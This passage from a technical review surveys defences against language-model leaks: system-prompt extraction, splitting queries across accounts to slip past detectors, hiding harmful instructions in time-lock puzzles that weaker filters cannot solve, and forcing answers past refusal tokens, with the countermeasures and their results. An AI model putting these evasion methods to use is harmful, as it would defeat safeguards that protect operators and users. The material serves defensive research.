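Λ = (density of M among answers with the prompt) / (density of M among answers without it)

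The service treats the answer as a leak if Λ is above a cut-off. The operator sets the cut-off by choosing what share of leaks the test may miss (5% in the main experiments). Allowing more misses lets the assistant follow its real prompt more often.

The researchers tested the defence on 79 system prompts from OpenAI's store of customised chatbots. One attack requested the prompt directly or through a disguised task. The other put ordinary questions to the assistant and used the text-only inverter to reconstruct the prompt from its answers. The table gives token F1, so a lower score means better protection:

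| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, direct or disguised requests | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary questions | Mistral 7B, direct or disguised requests | Mistral 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Telling the model to keep the prompt secret | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| Having another model rewrite suspicious questions | 48.8 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
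| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

The last row shows the score when there is nothing to leak, which is above zero because any two English texts of this kind share some words. PromptKeeper came within about half a point of that score against direct requests, but left a gap against ordinary questions, most clearly on Mistral. Telling the model to keep the secret had almost no effect.

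A replacement answer ignores the operator's instructions, so users sometimes get a generic assistant. The operator also has to repeat the preparation for each new system prompt, which is impractical if the prompt changes with every question. The test needs the logprobs of the whole answer, which an operator who builds on another company's model may not have because the provider has hidden them to prevent leaks. Jiang and colleagues used open models partly for this reason, and didn't test any larger than 8 billion parameters.

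### Limiting the number of questions

Many attacks need a large number of queries, so a service can defend against them by capping queries. How much this helps depends on how fast the secret leaks. The simulated attack on private keys by Debenedetti and colleagues took about 340,000 queries per key, which would take one account almost a year at a limit of 1,000 a day. But no practical limit would stop the attack in the PIN study, which needed only about 20 lists of numbers, or prevent an unfiltered probability list from revealing "Heron" in a single reply.

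An attacker can also divide the work between accounts. With 340 accounts, recovering the private key would take a day. Dividing the work also makes it harder for a service to detect suspicious patterns, because each account may look innocent on its own. To catch the attacker, the service has to pool everyone's queries, and the pooled record can reveal what other people have asked, as it did in the experiment with pictures.

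Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that a detector that protects privacy by judging each user separately can't resist someone with many accounts. They suggest, but didn't test, having the service reject a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones, so that a single rejection would reveal less about whether a particular query was in the record. Identity checks would make extra accounts harder to open, but users would give up some privacy by identifying themselves.

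### When the filter is weaker than the model

A filter also has to recognise what it should block, usually with much less computing power than the model it guards. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is sometimes impossible.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In one design, the solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The puzzle's creator knows the two prime numbers whose product is n and can use them to get the answer faster.

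The first theorem concerns filters that inspect prompts. It states that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a second source of prompts that can make the model produce harmful output, and that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish the second source's prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful instruction is hidden inside an ordinary-looking prompt, in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and the filter doesn't.

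The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, both exist, as most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the filter's developer can query the model freely but can't see its weights, and that the filter must let nearly all harmless prompts through. It proves only that some models with this weakness exist. The model in the proof has a special mode for solving puzzles, so the result doesn't establish that any particular commercial model has the weakness.

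The gap in computing power, at least, is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. They argue that a developer can't make a model safe through external safeguards that use only a small fraction of the resources that went into its abilities.

The second theorem, on output filters, holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it assumes that the harm itself is hard to assess. The paper gives the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients, where the damage might become clear only much later. The researchers acknowledge that a filter would be easy to build if the harm were easy to recognise in the text. Checking an answer for the word "Heron" is easy, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reliable check for a codename. The theorem matters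 more for advice whose consequences nobody can judge quickly.

A third result extends the first to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. All three results assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Constitutional Classifiers++ reads the model's internal activations, so the results don't cover it, but that doesn't prove it secure. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights.

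### Training a model to change the subject

None of the defences described so far protects a model with downloadable weights, because someone can run the model on their own computer without any of these defences. The only defences that come with a downloaded model are those made by changing its weights.

Qi and colleagues had already made models more robust by training them on answers that start to comply and then refuse. But a caller who controls the token scores can suppress refusal words late in an answer as well as at its start. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models not to rely on refusal words. When forced to begin an answer helpfully, the model gives harmless information on a related subject. For example, if asked how to steal from a museum, it explains how museums protect their collections.

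They started with 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o turn each into a harmless question on the same topic. They combined these with 34 helpful-sounding openings to make 3,400 training examples. Each example contained a harmful instruction and two replies with the same opening, one that answered the harmless question and one that answered the harmful instruction. Since the openings were identical, the model could learn the difference only from what followed. The main part of the training objective was to minimise

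L = −log σ(β log P(safe reply) − β log P(harmful reply))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. L gets smaller as the safe reply becomes more probable relative to the harmful one. A second term raises the probability of the safe reply itself to keep the model's writing fluent.

The researchers then attacked three small models with the 520 AdvBench requests, controlling both the opening and the scores of refusal words. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was harmful:

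| Model | Harmful answers before the training | After Strategic Deflection | After training on late refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 34.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | 8.5% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 13.1% | Not tested |

Retraining had little effect on the models' other abilities. Scores on four short tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by a few points at most in either direction, except for a rise from 0.66 to 0.72 on one test. Without manipulation, the retrained models still refused most harmful requests outright, though Llama 3.2's refusal rate fell from 95.8% to 85.6%.

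These results cover only one type of attack, and its forced opening closely resembled those in the training data, so they don't show how the models would handle a very different attack. The outcome also depended heavily on the training method. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on the same examples with a more common method, direct preference optimisation, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% with the other method.

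Deflection can mislead honest users too. If the model misclassifies a harmless question as harmful and deflects, the user may not notice that it has answered a different question. With a refusal, they would at least know that they won't get an answer. Deflection also targets harmful advice, so it doesn't protect a PIN in the prompt or a memorised passage.

### Removing the knowledge

A developer who leaves dangerous material out of the training data doesn't have to hide it later. If the model never learned a specific fact and can't infer it, no interface setting or forced token can extract it, even from downloaded weights. Of the defences against leaks of harmful knowledge, this one depends least on controlling what the caller can do.

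It works best for specific facts that are hard to guess, since a model that keeps trying can guess an easy one by chance. A model may also be able to piece together an answer from harmless material, or find the missing facts in a document the user supplies.

The main drawback of filtering training data is that dangerous and useful knowledge often appear in the same texts. A developer who removes everything about how viruses spread also makes the model worse at helping doctors. The developer also has to decide what to remove before training begins, because starting again is expensive.

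Unlearning avoids the expense but is less reliable, because a fact may still appear when someone samples many answers. Even when a model passes such a test, unlearning may have only suppressed the fact in its answers and left it in the weights.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

Removing training data doesn't protect a secret that the operator puts in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues write that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about PINs, and they found that instructions are a poor substitute for withholding the secret. Telling the model not to let the password affect its numbers reduced the accuracy of single-list identification from 79.2% to 60.0%. Telling it to act as if there were no password reduced accuracy to 50.4%, still well above the 20% expected by chance.

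A simple classifier could read the first digit of the PIN with 97.8% accuracy from the model's internal values just as the model began its list of random numbers. The model was processing the PIN even though the task had nothing to do with it.

If a bank puts a customer's PIN in its assistant's prompt for verification, the PIN can affect every answer. The bank could instead have a separate program compare the customer's entry with the stored PIN and return to the assistant only whether they match. The assistant's probabilities then can't depend on the PIN beyond that result. A caller can still test guesses, but each wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 possible PINs, and the program can lock the account after a few attempts.

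This separation works for credentials because the model doesn't need them in its input. It can't hide instructions about tone or company policy, since those only take effect if they are in the input. Whether it can hide a codename depends on the assistant's task. An assistant that never has to discuss the project can do without the word "Heron", but one that searches the project's files for employees will probably retrieve text containing it.

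### Limiting what an answer can depend on

Where a model has to use sensitive data, a developer can try to limit how much any one item affects the result. Differential privacy makes this precise. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ in a single record. For any possible outcome of training, the method guarantees that

P(outcome | D) ≤ exp(ε) × P(outcome | D′)

Differential privacy limits how much including one record in the training data can change the probability of any outcome. The parameter ε sets this limit, and the smaller it is, the less the outcome can reveal about the record. When ε is 1, including the record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The usual version also allows a small probability that the limit fails, such as 1 in 100,000. Developers enforce the limit during training by capping each example's influence and adding random noise, which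 usually makes the model less accurate.

The guarantee covers only the steps that the developer included in the calculation, so it doesn't extend to a memorisation filter. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same problem with deduplication, which removes repeated items from the training data. Developers do this partly to protect privacy, because models are more likely to memorise repeated items.

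To test this, the researchers added 256 near-copies of one picture to a collection of images. If the original was present, the deduplication program removed the copies, and if it was absent, the copies stayed. A single picture could therefore change 256 training examples, whereas the privacy calculation assumed it could change only one. From the finished models, the researchers estimated how weak the protection really was:

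| ε according to the calculation | ε measured for the whole system | Maximum change in likelihood according to the calculation | Change that the measured ε allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7.5 | 2.7 times | About 1,800 times |
| 1.5 | At least 17 | 4.5 times | About 24 million times |
| 3 | At least 22 | 20 times | About 3.6 billion times |

The calculation was correct for the data that reached the training program, but it did not cover the step before training. The experiment assumed an attacker who could plant the copies, which is easier when a company collects its data from the open web than when it uses only its own records.

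The same kind of limit could in principle protect a secret in the prompt, but it would have to cover all the answers combined. In the earlier example of an assistant whose codename was either Heron or Falcon, each answer favoured Heron by 1.2 to 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.18. After 20 answers, ε adds up to about 3.6, which corresponds to odds of about 38 to 1 for Heron. A limit on each answer therefore protects a secret only if the service also limits the number of answers. A strict limit would also stop the prompt from working, since an instruction to reply in French, for example, is supposed to change the answer a great deal.

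Bhardwaj and colleagues tried a simpler form of noise, with no mathematical guarantee. While the model was writing its lists, they added random amounts to the logits of the 22 tokens used for numbers. The noise had a standard deviation (its typical size) of 2 in one test and 4 in another. They measured the damage to the model's ordinary writing by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between:

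| Noise | PINs recovered | Perplexity with noise on number tokens only | Perplexity with noise on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| Standard deviation 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

The comparison is rough because it covers only six PINs and the noisy runs used a more compressed copy of the model than the run without noise. The noise did modest harm because both the secret and the task consisted of numbers, so only number tokens needed noise. A password made of letters could affect almost any word, so protecting it this way might require noise on every token. At the higher noise level, that made the model's perplexity about 30 times worse.
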